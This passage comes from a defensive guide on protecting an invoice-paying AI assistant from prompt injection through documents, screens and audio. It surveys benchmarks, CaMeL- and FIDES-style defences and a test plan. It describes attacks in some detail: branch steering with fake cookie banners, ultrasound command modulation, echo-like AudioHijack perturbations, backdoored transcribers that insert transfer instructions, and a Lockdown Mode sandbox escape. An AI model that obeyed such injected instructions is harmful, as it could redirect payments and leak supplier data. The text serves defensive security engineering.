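Perplexity described Comet's defences the same month in *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Comet* (2025). The defences include classifiers that check for injections, including ones in images, before the agent acts. A company would need the classifiers' detection rates on faint text and false positive rates on ordinary pages to judge whether this solves the problem Brave found. It should also check that the classifiers receive both the screenshot and any text OCR extracts from it.

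### Outside tests of agents

Independent researchers have generally found higher attack success rates than the developers' newest system cards report, but they mostly tested older models. In VPI-Bench, for example, attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded at rates at least four times the 4.1% that attackers achieved against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's screen-operating scenarios. Anthropic's models have probably improved a great deal, but the two tests used different attacks and tasks, so the improvement can't be calculated from these numbers.

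Gray Swan's benchmark is partly independent. Gray Swan runs it and human competitors wrote the attacks, but model developers helped create it, and Anthropic chose which results to publish in its card. Anthropic leaves out models that the competitors attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published attack success rates would probably rise if skilled people targeted Fable 5.1 directly.

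A report published the same day as Anthropic's card gives a much less reassuring figure for a different kind of agent. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a researcher asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a web page and got it to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the agent was behaving as designed.

The 80% is the highest rate the researcher obtained, so it does not estimate the average risk. The developer's response matters more to a buyer, because a developer may not count an outcome as a security failure if it considers the user responsible for approving the action or isolating the agent. The invoice company should define failure itself, as any payment, message or disclosure that an outsider caused and no employee wanted.

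### Changing a model's internal activity

Two research methods try to make an existing model more resistant without retraining it. *ARGUS* (2025) is designed for instructions in images, video and audio. Its researchers found that a model's tendency to follow one instruction or another corresponds to certain directions in its internal activations, the numbers that it computes while processing an input. ARGUS pushes the activations towards following the user:

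*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the chosen direction and α is the strength of the push. Too strong a push makes the model worse at its ordinary work, so ARGUS searches for a direction that affects that work as little as possible and adjusts the strength to the input. It first uses a detector to determine whether to apply the push, and finally checks whether the push worked.

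The detector avoids unnecessary work on harmless files, but an attack it misses may never trigger the defence. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need a separate defence for each type of file, because it acts inside the model, where pictures and sound have already become activations.

*LaSM* (2025) defends screen-operating agents against distracting pop-ups. It found that the model's attention differed most between correct and incorrect actions in certain layers. LaSM multiplies the output of parts of those layers to focus the model on the area relevant to the user's task. It was tested on 12 types of pop-up and four models, and resisted over 98% of the attacks when combined with a warning in the prompt.

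LaSM's results may not carry over to the invoice assistant, because a pop-up competes with the task for the model's attention, whereas an injected line on an invoice is part of the document the model has to read. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a company that uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through an ordinary API can't use either. A company running an open-weight model could try them but would have to maintain the modified model itself.

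Anthropic does not mention ARGUS or LaSM in its description of its agents' safeguards. Its probes flag suspicious content, and other parts of the system determine the response, whereas ARGUS and LaSM change how the model processes the content. For now, the two methods are better treated as research than as products a team can buy.

### Choosing a model for the invoice assistant

The invoice assistant reads files and calls tools, so Gray Swan's results for tool use are the closest match. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 in those tests was 0.0% after 15 attempts. This is good evidence for email bodies and extracted text if the company uses the model with the same settings, but much weaker evidence for scans, because Anthropic does not report results for images separately.

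A cheaper model may resist injection well enough for some tasks. In October, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs 90% less per token than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when operating a graphical interface.

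If that weakness comes from how the model handles instructions in pictures, it would also affect an assistant that reads scanned invoices but never clicks on a screen. The team should test Haiku on scans before using it to save money, or use it only for invoices whose text ordinary software has already extracted and checked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions, so buyers should read the full section, not just the comparison.

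The choice can matter even when success rates are low. Suppose the company receives 48 malicious invoices a year, each a single attempt. A success rate of 3.77% would lead to about 1.8 successful attacks a year, while 0.1% would lead to one about every 21 years. These rates come from different tests of different models, so they don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is more resistant. To compare them, the company needs rates measured with the same attacks on its own system.

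Even the lower rate would not justify giving the model unrestricted access to the company's bank account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a May 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, Gray Swan, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that more resistant models are not enough. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the important rules in the surrounding system. The payment software would then refuse to pay an unapproved account, whichever model made the request.

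## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Even a very resistant model will sometimes follow an injected instruction. A company can prepare for this by restricting what a deceived assistant can do. Some restrictions only require changing settings, while others require redesigning the assistant.

### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

The accounts-payable assistant does not need to browse the web, add new payees or search other employees' mail. Removing unnecessary tools helps against every kind of injection, whether it arrives in text, an image or a recording. The company can also narrow the remaining tools. A tool that pays a named invoice to an approved supplier is much less useful to a thief than one that sends any amount to any account.

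An attacker can still misuse the remaining tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system is allowed to send email, an injected prompt can leak data in a plausible message. Willison (2026) recalls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The invoice assistant has all three. Its developers can most easily reduce the private data, by loading only the records of the supplier whose invoice the assistant is handling.

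Browser agents need similar limits on which websites they can use. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design with two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component that never reads web pages decides which sites are relevant. The model does not receive frames from unlisted sites, such as advertisements embedded in a page. Google's simpler first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

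Developers can restrict the internet access of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to chosen domains and types of request. OpenAI labels the internet access setting "Elevated Risk" (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026).

### Reading files without the power to act

An assistant can read an untrusted file in a session that has no tools for paying, sending or saving anything. An injected instruction could then distort the answer but could not trigger an action.

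Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, which enforces such limits in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES attaches two labels to everything the agent reads, one for whether the content is trusted and one for how confidential it is. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the tool's rules. A developer can block the payment tool once the agent has read anything untrusted, even if the injection has fully deceived the model.

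FIDES has been available since May 2026, but Microsoft calls it experimental and developers have to turn it on. They also have to label every source of data, because FIDES treats unlabelled content as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the mailbox tool, FIDES would treat every supplier's email as trusted.

### Blocking outgoing links and images

Blocking outside links and images closes the route that EchoLeak used, even if the system doesn't recognise the injection. Chrome's agent has a fixed check that restricts model-written web addresses to known, public ones, because a model could put private data into an address it made up.

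ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, may stop ChatGPT from displaying images in ordinary answers, and turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. OpenAI introduced it for enterprise and similar plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is off by default, and users can disable it for a single chat.

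The mode has several gaps that an administrator could overlook:

- It does not affect Codex's network access.
- It does not automatically disable every connected app in a managed workspace, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow.
- It leaves file uploads on, and an instruction in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer.

OpenAI says most users do not need Lockdown Mode. Willison welcomes the mode but reasonably concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

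In November 2026, Check Point's researchers showed that Lockdown Mode itself could fail. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that ChatGPT displayed previews of web code inside a sandbox, an isolated area with restricted access, but pop-up windows could escape it and ignore the mode's limits. The rule against outgoing data was sound, but one component did not enforce it. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

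Lockdown Mode is a setting for ChatGPT accounts, so a company with its own assistant has to build equivalent limits. The invoice team can restrict the assistant to plain-text emails without links or images, and let the assistant's server connect only to the model provider, the mail server, the supplier database and the bank.

### Protecting settings and memory

An attack lasts longer if it changes something the assistant will read again, such as the configuration file in the OpenClaw attack. With FIDES, a developer can block such changes by setting the file-writing tool to refuse calls when untrusted content is in use. Lockdown Mode does not affect ChatGPT's memory, which users and administrators control separately.

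The invoice assistant doesn't need to edit its own instructions, payment limits or supplier records. The company should give it read-only access to all three through database and file system permissions, which apply regardless of the model's output. Free-form memory is riskier because a note that a supplier "has confirmed its new account" could mislead the assistant months after the malicious email arrived. The company can avoid this by clearing the assistant's memory before each invoice.

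### Confirmations and approval fatigue

Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, including banking sites, and before it signs in with a saved password. Google identifies the sensitive sites using a fixed list. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to" pause for permission or ask the user to complete the step. This safeguard is weaker because it relies partly on a model recognising that an action is important.

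In FIDES, a developer can turn a blocked tool call into a request for approval, which names the tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft acknowledges that these approvals are coarse. A clerk deciding whether to release a payment needs to see the payee, amount and account number, the account the company last paid, and the invoice. The software should take the payment details from the tool call, because a deceived model writing the request could describe a different payment from the one it was about to make.

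Approval is worthless if people get too many requests to check properly. FIDES treats the rest of a run as untrusted once untrusted content enters it, and the invoice assistant always reads an invoice before paying. If the payment tool refused untrusted content, all 4,000 monthly payments would therefore need approval. At 30 seconds each, that is about 33 hours a month, or about 190 approvals per working day, and clerks would soon approve them without looking. If an automatic check cleared 98% of the payments, the remaining 80 would take 40 minutes a month, and clerks would have a reason to look closely at each one.

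### Separating planning from reading

The measures above restrict a model that reads untrusted content and also chooses what to do next. A more thorough design splits this work between two models. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known example. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works and extend it. For an invoice, the process would be as follows:

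1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice that a supplier sent today. A planning model receives this request and the tool descriptions, but not the email or the invoice.
2. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the invoice, extract the amount and account number, make the payment, send a receipt.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs a value from the invoice, it calls a second model, which reads the file but has no tools. This model must return a value of a fixed type, such as a number.
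4. The software stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may see it. The planning model never sees the value.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written by the company examines these records and allows or refuses the call.

The invoice may also contain an instruction to forward the supplier list to an outside address. The reading model may be deceived, but it can return only an amount and an account number. The program has no step for forwarding anything, so the attack fails even if nobody detects the instruction, whether it was in the text layer or the page image.

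The types have to be narrow for this to work well. If the program asks for a free-text summary and emails it to a manager, an attacker who controls the reading model's output can write that email.

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it runs, and can therefore enforce rules about order. A company could require that no payment happens until the software has checked for duplicates:

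**A**[¬pay **U** duplicate_checked]

This means "pay" stays false until "duplicate checked" becomes true on every possible path through the program. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team's assistant, the extension caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. If a plan fails the check, the planning model receives a description of the problem and tries again before the system calls any tool.

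### What separation costs in usefulness

*AgentSys* (2026), *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AutoDojo* (2026) compare CaMeL with other defences on the AgentDojo benchmark. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL only on the benchmark's harmless tasks.

| Test | Harmless tasks completed without a defence | Harmless tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success rate with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys*, GPT-4o mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
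| *SecureClaw* | Not given | 29.9% | 0% (0 of 629 attempts) |
| *AutoDojo*, GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 0% |
| *AutoDojo*, GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not given | 50.5% | Not tested |

The security results are excellent, but the loss of usefulness is large. The loss was smaller with the newer GPT model, which suggests that poor planning causes part of it. Nikolaou and colleagues also found planning failures. With both CaMeL and their extension of it, 22 of their 97 tasks failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks under their security rules, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks.

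CaMeL also needs better tool documentation than an ordinary agent does. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the tool's description must specify the output format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add these formats to every tool description in its benchmarks. It fairly describes this as a modest, one-time job for the developer.

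Tasks in which each step depends on the last are harder to defend. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark of such tasks, and GPT-4o completed far fewer of them with each defence tested than it did with none.

Paying invoices is far more predictable. The steps are nearly always the same, so the company's developers could write the program themselves, test it, and use a model only to read the files. This keeps CaMeL's main protection and removes the risk of a bad plan. However, a clerk would have to handle unusual requests, such as splitting one bill between two departments.

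### Planning before seeing the screen

An agent that operates a screen seems badly suited to this design, because it normally looks at the screen before deciding where to click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model write a program with branches for everything the screen might show. Their method would be useful to the invoice company if its assistant had to log in to suppliers' websites.

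The program repeatedly prompts a vision-language model to describe the screen, uses another model to check that description against an expected state, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and follows the branch for that result. Programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

The researchers tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and report that it keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed alone. With the separated design, the agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt rate is the relevant one for payments, since a company cannot make the same payment several times and keep only the best result.

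The reported improvement of up to 19% for UI-TARS, a small open-weight model, comes from comparing three attempts with one. With one attempt per task, UI-TARS completed 60 of 339 tasks alone and 51 with the separated design.

Given five attempts at each of 17 tasks, the system completed 12 with GPT-5 as the planning model and 5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The separated design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planning model again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

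### Steering the agent down a permitted branch

An attacker cannot add a step to a program that already exists, but can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their main example, the attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. The program is written to handle cookie banners, so it queries the vision-language model for the position of the "accept" button. The model returns the position of the fake button, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website without taking any step outside the program.

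The second attack, which required the model's weights, used computed pixel changes in a banner on a medical website. The agent clicked on a particular drug instead of the database it was looking for, and the model gave a plausible reason for the choice.

The researchers tested two checkers. The first compared the proposed click with the page's underlying structure, and the second also had an independent model examine the screenshot. The first flagged 6 of 10 fake banners in standard Google advertisements, and the second flagged 5 of 10 in a more flexible advertising format. The first also wrongly flagged 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the second 3 of 17, mostly because they mistook genuine cookie banners for fakes. These samples are tiny, but a checker that misses about half the attacks and interrupts about a fifth of normal tasks gives too little protection for the disruption it causes.

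Rules on tool calls don't help much either when a model operates a website by clicking. A rule can refer to an action like "send money", but the effect of "click at this position" depends on what is on the screen. A company should therefore have the model use a supplier's API instead of its website when both are available.

### Whether any such design is in production

Of the products described here, FIDES is the most similar to CaMeL. By default, it hides untrusted content from the main model and passes it to a second model that has no tools. Companies can install it today, but Microsoft is still asking for feedback on its basic defaults, and the second model can answer only one question at a time. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes that apply the same idea to GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. CaMeL and its computer-use version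 are available as research code.

Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, the separate model that checks each action. Google Cloud describes the same component in Chrome's auto browse feature. However, Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, so an injection can influence the plan, and the critic has to detect it. The critic is a useful additional check, but it does not provide CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted text cannot add a step.

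FIDES meets some of the conditions for a production-grade defence because companies can use it and Microsoft documents and maintains it. A team deploying it would still have to measure how it performs on files, and the feature is experimental and may change without much notice.

### False bank details in a permitted payment

Separation prevents an injected invoice from triggering a new tool, but the invoice still supplies the account number. If an attacker changes that number, the program makes the payment the clerk asked for and sends it to the wrong account. Foerster and colleagues consider fund transfers difficult to attack on a screen because the attacker must falsify at least two readings, such as the recipient field and the confirm button, but with a payment tool the attacker needs to falsify only the account number.

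*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured how well defences handle false data of this kind, using agents based on GPT-5.2. CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack. The other defences let through 22.2% to 50.0% of attacks, including CaMeL's normal mode at 23.1%. The strict mode also tracks when untrusted data decides which branch of a program runs. For example, if a program pays invoices marked "urgent" at once and holds the rest for a clerk, an attacker can bypass the clerk by adding that word, even though it never becomes part of the payment.

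Rules about types of action are not enough, because an attack can use the same type of action as the user's task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) put 14 of the AgentDojo cases it classified (78%) in a category for such attacks.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that would prevent the fraud:

**AG**(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

The system must never send money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. For the invoice assistant, this rule would block every payment, because both values come from the invoice. The company therefore needs to confirm them with a source the sender does not control.

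The account number should come from the supplier record. The payment tool should accept a supplier's internal reference and an invoice number but have no field for an account, so that a false account number on an invoice cannot redirect a payment. Ordinary code then takes the account from the record and compares it with the one on the invoice. If they match, the payment can proceed. If they differ, the software holds the invoice, and a clerk calls the supplier on a number already in the record.

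The other values need checks too.

| Value on the invoice | Check outside the model | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Pay only the account in the supplier record | Someone fraudulently changes the record |
| Supplier | Match the tax number and purchase order to one approved supplier | The attacker is an approved supplier |
| Amount | Compare with the purchase order and the goods received | A small overcharge within the allowed difference |
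| Invoice number | Reject a number already paid to that supplier | The same bill arrives under a new number |

These checks require a small exception in CaMeL's tracking. In Nikolaou and colleagues' version, a value calculated from untrusted data is also untrusted. If the software looks up an account using the supplier's name from the invoice, that account would still count as untrusted. The company therefore has to declare that a value becomes trusted once the matching code has confirmed it. That code should be short, contain no model, and get more careful review than anything else in the system.

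The supplier record then becomes the obvious target. The assistant should not be able to change it, even when an email asks it to, and a second employee should approve every new supplier and every change of account. These requests are rare compared with payments, so staff can spend ten minutes on each.

The same checks work without CaMeL or FIDES, and the team should build them first. They protect the money even if the assistant is an ordinary agent that reads everything, but such an agent could still leak data or send a false message. Separation is worth the extra work if the assistant can see confidential records from many suppliers or write to people outside the company.

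## Defending systems that listen to audio

A chained system transcribes a supplier's voice note before passing it to the accounts-payable assistant, while a direct-audio model receives the sound itself. The team should choose between these designs first, because the choice determines which attacks can work.

### How an instruction gets in

| What the attacker uses | Chained system | Direct-audio model |
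|---|---|---|
| Audible speech in a recording or meeting | The transcriber writes the command down | The model receives the command with the rest of the speech |
| Background speech while the user talks | The transcript may mix it with the user's words | The model may treat it as a new request |
| Sound outside human hearing | The microphone turns it into speech, which the transcriber writes down | The microphone turns it into speech, which the model receives |
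| Adversarial perturbation | It must make the transcriber write false words, or none | It must make the model produce the attacker's output |

The easiest way to attack a system that listens to audio is to speak the instruction aloud. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which presents a detector for malicious speech, points out that transcribers write down harmful commands as accurately as any other speech. The transcript delivers the attack, but a text filter can also inspect it.

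Ultrasound attacks exploit a flaw in microphones. The attacker plays a tone of frequency *f*, too high for people to hear, and varies its strength to follow the waveform of a spoken command, *x*(*t*):

*s*(*t*) = [1 + *m* · *x*(*t*)] cos(2π*ft*)

Here *m* sets how strongly the tone varies. A microphone's output includes a small part proportional to the square of its input, and

*s*² = ½[1 + *m* · *x*(*t*)]² [1 + cos(4π*ft*)]

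Multiplying this out produces the term *m* · *x*(*t*), which is the original speech at ordinary frequencies. The recording now contains a command that nobody in the room heard. Software that removes ultrasound from the recording leaves the command in place, because the command is no longer ultrasound.

A perturbation can also stop a transcriber from producing text. Schneider describes a 0.64-second sound that, when placed before a recording, made OpenAI's Whisper return no text more than 97% of the time. If a company used Whisper only to check what a direct-audio model received, it might see an empty transcript while the model processed the whole recording.

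Two further attacks involve no unusual sound. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tampered with speech models to make them add a bank-transfer instruction to the transcript whenever a particular person spoke. In a sandbox, an ordinary agent that received the transcript then carried out harmful transfers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public attack competition, includes an example of an email containing an invented transcript of a voice memo. Attacks that, like this one, hid instructions in normal-looking content succeeded 3.4% of the time. The invoice company should therefore get its transcriber from a source it trusts and treat any "transcript" in an email as part of the email.

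### The strongest attacks on commercial models

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) added malicious commands to recordings of a user speaking. The attacker had no access to the model's weights, system instructions or tools. Across ten ways of disguising the command, an average of 69.1% of attempts succeeded on Gemini 3 Pro and 49.6% on GPT-4o-audio. On Gemini, commands in ultrasound succeeded 92% of the time, those in a foreign language 90.5%, and whispered ones 16%. The victim might well notice that something had gone wrong, because Gemini completed the user's own request in 93% of cases without an attack and 41% with one.

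Those figures come from audio mixed by software. In separate tests that played the audio through the air at half a metre, the average success rate was 69% when the loudspeaker faced the microphone and 28% when it was at a right angle to it. On a commercial Doubao phone, inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time in a study with 20 volunteers. In one demonstration, the phone's assistant texted the user's live location to the attacker.

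*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, an attack that needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. It computes a perturbation that sounds like room echo and makes the model's answer contain text chosen by the attacker, such as a tool call. The researchers computed each perturbation using 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. Average success rates on 13 open models ranged from 79% to 96%.

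They then sent recordings to models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral, and triggered unauthorised tool calls in 41% to 65% of cases. They used only recordings that had already worked on a local model, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower. The hosted models were also closely related to the local ones, and Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack transfers poorly between model families. They did not test it on GPT or Gemini.

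In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary loudspeakers to play near-ultrasound, at 17 to 22 kHz. They tested whether the attack could jailbreak models, not whether it could trigger unwanted actions. Grok-4 answered up to 78% of the harmful requests, and GLM-4-Air up to 94%. Both models received transcripts, so transcribing the audio first did not prevent the attack. In a listening test, 32 people could not reliably tell the attack from background sound alone.

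| Attack | What the attacker needs | Success on commercial models | Through the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Li and colleagues | A sound source near the user | 69.1% on Gemini 3 Pro, 49.6% on GPT-4o-audio | Worked in separate tests |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Weights of the same or a related model | 58% on Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Voxtral Mini, 41% on Voxtral Small (tool calls) | No test reported |
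| Ling and colleagues | A loudspeaker, and an open model for preparing the wording | Up to 78% on Grok-4 and 94% on GLM-4-Air (jailbreaks) | Worked; on Grok-4, 78% at 1 m and 76% at 4 m |

An attacker who emails a voice note controls the file but not the sound in the company's office. Plain speech and AudioHijack are therefore bigger threats to the invoice assistant than ultrasound, although the ultrasound results are more dramatic.

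### Filtering the sound

Resampling, noise reduction and compression can all damage a perturbation. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) measured this on Qwen2-Audio, an open model. They computed a noise that made the model output its wake phrase, then submitted both the original file and an iPhone recording of a laptop playing it.

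| Processing | Attack success: original file | Attack success: recorded through the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate changed by 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Compression with EnCodec, up to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| Compression with EnCodec, 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

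The column for the original file applies to an emailed voice note, and the defences did worse there. The attacker had also not prepared for any of these defences. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that attackers would adapt, since their own noise failed when shifted in time until they allowed for such shifts while computing it.

The AudioHijack attack looks harder to filter out. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to detect it by checking how much resampling, filtering and two other distortions changed the model's output. Each detection method scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They suggest that the distortions failed to remove the attack's echo-like perturbation.

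Band limiting, which discards frequencies outside the range of speech, doesn't stop an audible command and can destroy evidence of an inaudible one. Ling and colleagues looked for traces of near-ultrasound in recordings from three devices. A Redmi phone kept the traces, but an iPhone 14 Pro and a Hikvision microphone filtered them out. The jailbreak still succeeded 78% of the time on those two devices, compared with 68% on the Redmi.

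### Checking who is speaking

Liu, Li and colleagues built CADV, a defence against injected commands that overlap with the user's speech. It separates the recording into two tracks and blocks the request only if the second track is loud enough, seems to come from a different speaker, and contains meaningful words. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice.

CADV cut the average success rate of one high-frequency attack from 70.6% to 2.3%, but the average success rate of foreign-language commands fell only from 72.4% to 29.0%. CADV wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of harmless requests with background noise from streets, stations, buses and parks, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. It can also fail if the attacker replays or clones the user's voice.

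None of this helps with a fraudulent voice note in which the attacker may be the only speaker. The company could compare the voice with earlier messages from the supplier, but it might then accept a cloned voice or reject a new employee at the supplier.

### Scanning the transcript

In a chained system, which transcribes audio before passing it to a language model, a text filter on the transcript covers both audible speech and ultrasound, because the model can follow an inaudible command only if it appears in the transcript. The filter has the same weaknesses as other text filters, so a politely spoken notice of new bank details may get through.

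A direct-audio model may act on something that a separate transcript omits, so the company can instead compare the transcript with the model's actions. If the model proposes sending an email and neither the transcript nor the clerk's request mentions one, the software blocks the email. This could catch AudioHijack because the recording's words are harmless and wouldn't explain the model's action.

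In the closest published test, Chen, Wang and colleagues asked a model under attack to check its own answers against the user's request. This check caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless cases, though it did better on openly malicious answers. A separate model that receives only text would be a better judge, but a team deploying one would have to measure how much better. Adding a warning with examples to the prompt lowered attack success by less than seven percentage points for most of the attacker's goals.

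Measuring how the model divides its attention between the recording and the user's request worked much better. This method caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% once the attacker adapted to it. It also requires access to the model's internals.

### What a company can buy

| Defence | Availability | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter on the transcript | Sold by several vendors | Commands missing from the transcript, polite requests |
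| Filter for audio files | Early access from Check Point; a service from Enkrypt | No published accuracy on injections |
| Resampling, noise reduction, compression | General audio software | Spoken commands, adapted perturbations |
| Frequency analysis for ultrasound | Research | Some devices remove the traces |
| Voice separation and speaker comparison (CADV) | Research code | Crowded rooms, cloned voices, a sender who is the attacker |
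| Comparing a transcript with the model's actions | The company has to build it | No measured detection rate for a separate transcript |

Researchers have also built models that screen speech. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) placed VoiceSHIELD-Small in front of other models and returned a fixed refusal whenever VoiceSHIELD-Small blocked a request. *AudioGuard* (2026) checks the words and the waveform separately, but it targets unsafe content, and an instruction to pay a bill does not count as unsafe.

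Only the text filter is close to good enough for production, and it protects a chained system far better than a direct one. This is a strong reason to use the chained design when the assistant can move money.

Audio may be easier to defend than text, as some practitioners believe, but only against attacks that leave a detectable physical trace, such as ultrasound on a device that preserves it or a second voice in a quiet room. An instruction spoken clearly by the sender leaves no such trace, and once transcribed it presents the same problem as an instruction in an email. AudioHijack was designed to resemble the echo of an ordinary room. Audio also takes longer to review than text because a clerk has to listen to a recording and can't skim it.

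### Delivering text as speech

Converting untrusted text to speech may weaken instructions that an attacker wrote in it. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Pictionary to turn such text into images, also tried speech. They used a text-to-speech model to read out documents containing their seven fixed attack templates, and gave the target model the audio without a transcript.

| Model | Attack success: text → speech | Legitimate tasks completed under attack: text → speech |
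|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 27.3% → 1.3% | 100% → 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 50.5% → 15.8% | 82.1% → 93.4% |

Zhang and colleagues call this a proof of concept and do not recommend deploying it. They did not adapt the attacks to speech, and one of the seven templates never reached Qwen as text because the service rejected it. Still, the result suggests a drawback of the chained design, since transcribing a spoken instruction may make the model more likely to follow it. The team should therefore apply the same protections to the transcript as to the text of an email.

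Reading invoices aloud to a model would be a poor defence, because speech makes exact values harder to recover. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, 2026) converted text tests of tool calling into audio. On one of them, scores fell by 1.8 points for Qwen3-Omni and 4.8 for GPT-Realtime-1.5. Most of the errors examined came from misunderstood values, which in a payment could be the amount or the account number.

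### A voice note about an invoice

Suppose a supplier emails a 40-second voice note asking the company to pay an attached invoice by Friday. The speaker adds that the supplier has changed banks and reads out a new account number. The recording also contains a perturbation meant to make a direct-audio model forward the supplier list. The company could handle it as follows:

1. Keep the original file, then make a compressed copy without metadata.
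2. Transcribe the copy with two unrelated transcribers. The perturbation would have to fool both in the same way to escape notice.
3. Compare the transcripts, and compare their length with the recording's. At a normal speaking pace, 40 seconds contains about 100 words, so an almost empty transcript is a reason to hold the message.
4. Scan the transcript together with the email and the invoice text.
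5. Give the transcript, but never the sound, to a model without tools. It returns only an invoice number and a type of request, such as "payment date" or "change of bank".
6. Send any change of bank to a clerk, who calls the supplier on the number already in its record.

The perturbation fails at step 5 because no direct-audio model receives the recording. The spoken account number may pass every scan, but the payment tool takes the account number from the supplier record.

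The comparison in step 3 has to tolerate ordinary mistakes. If each transcriber independently gets 3% of words wrong, the two will disagree on about six words in 100. As with PDF invoices, the software should therefore hold the note only if the transcripts differ on a number or on at least four words in a row. In a 100-word note, a run of four would occur by chance about 97 × 0.06⁴ times, or once in roughly 800 notes. The team should expect more holds than that, because real errors cluster around names, accents and background noise.

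If the company later lets clerks speak to the assistant, attackers could also use background speech and ultrasound to give it instructions. The assistant should then show each payment on the screen and wait for a click, since a spoken "yes" could come from the same loudspeaker as the attack.

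## Testing the defences

The invoice assistant's document check, filters, transcriber, model and payment tool could each pass their own tests while the complete system failed. For example, a filter that is very good at recognising instructions in photos doesn't help if the gateway never sends it the photo. The accounts-payable team should therefore email test files to the assistant, as an attacker would, and record what it does with them.

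### A procedure for the whole system

1. Build a copy of the live system with the same model, filter settings, gateway and cloud region. Replace the bank and the outgoing mail server with software that records each payment and message but sends nothing.
2. Fill the copy with invented suppliers. Give each one a unique account number and reference, so that the team can trace any leaked record.
3. Write down which outcomes count as failures. For this assistant, they include a payment to an account outside the supplier record, a message that gives one supplier's data to another, a skipped duplicate check, and any change to the assistant's instructions or memory.
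4. Email the attack files to the assistant with every defence turned off.
5. Turn the defences on and send the same files again, several times each.
6. Turn off one defence at a time and repeat the test.
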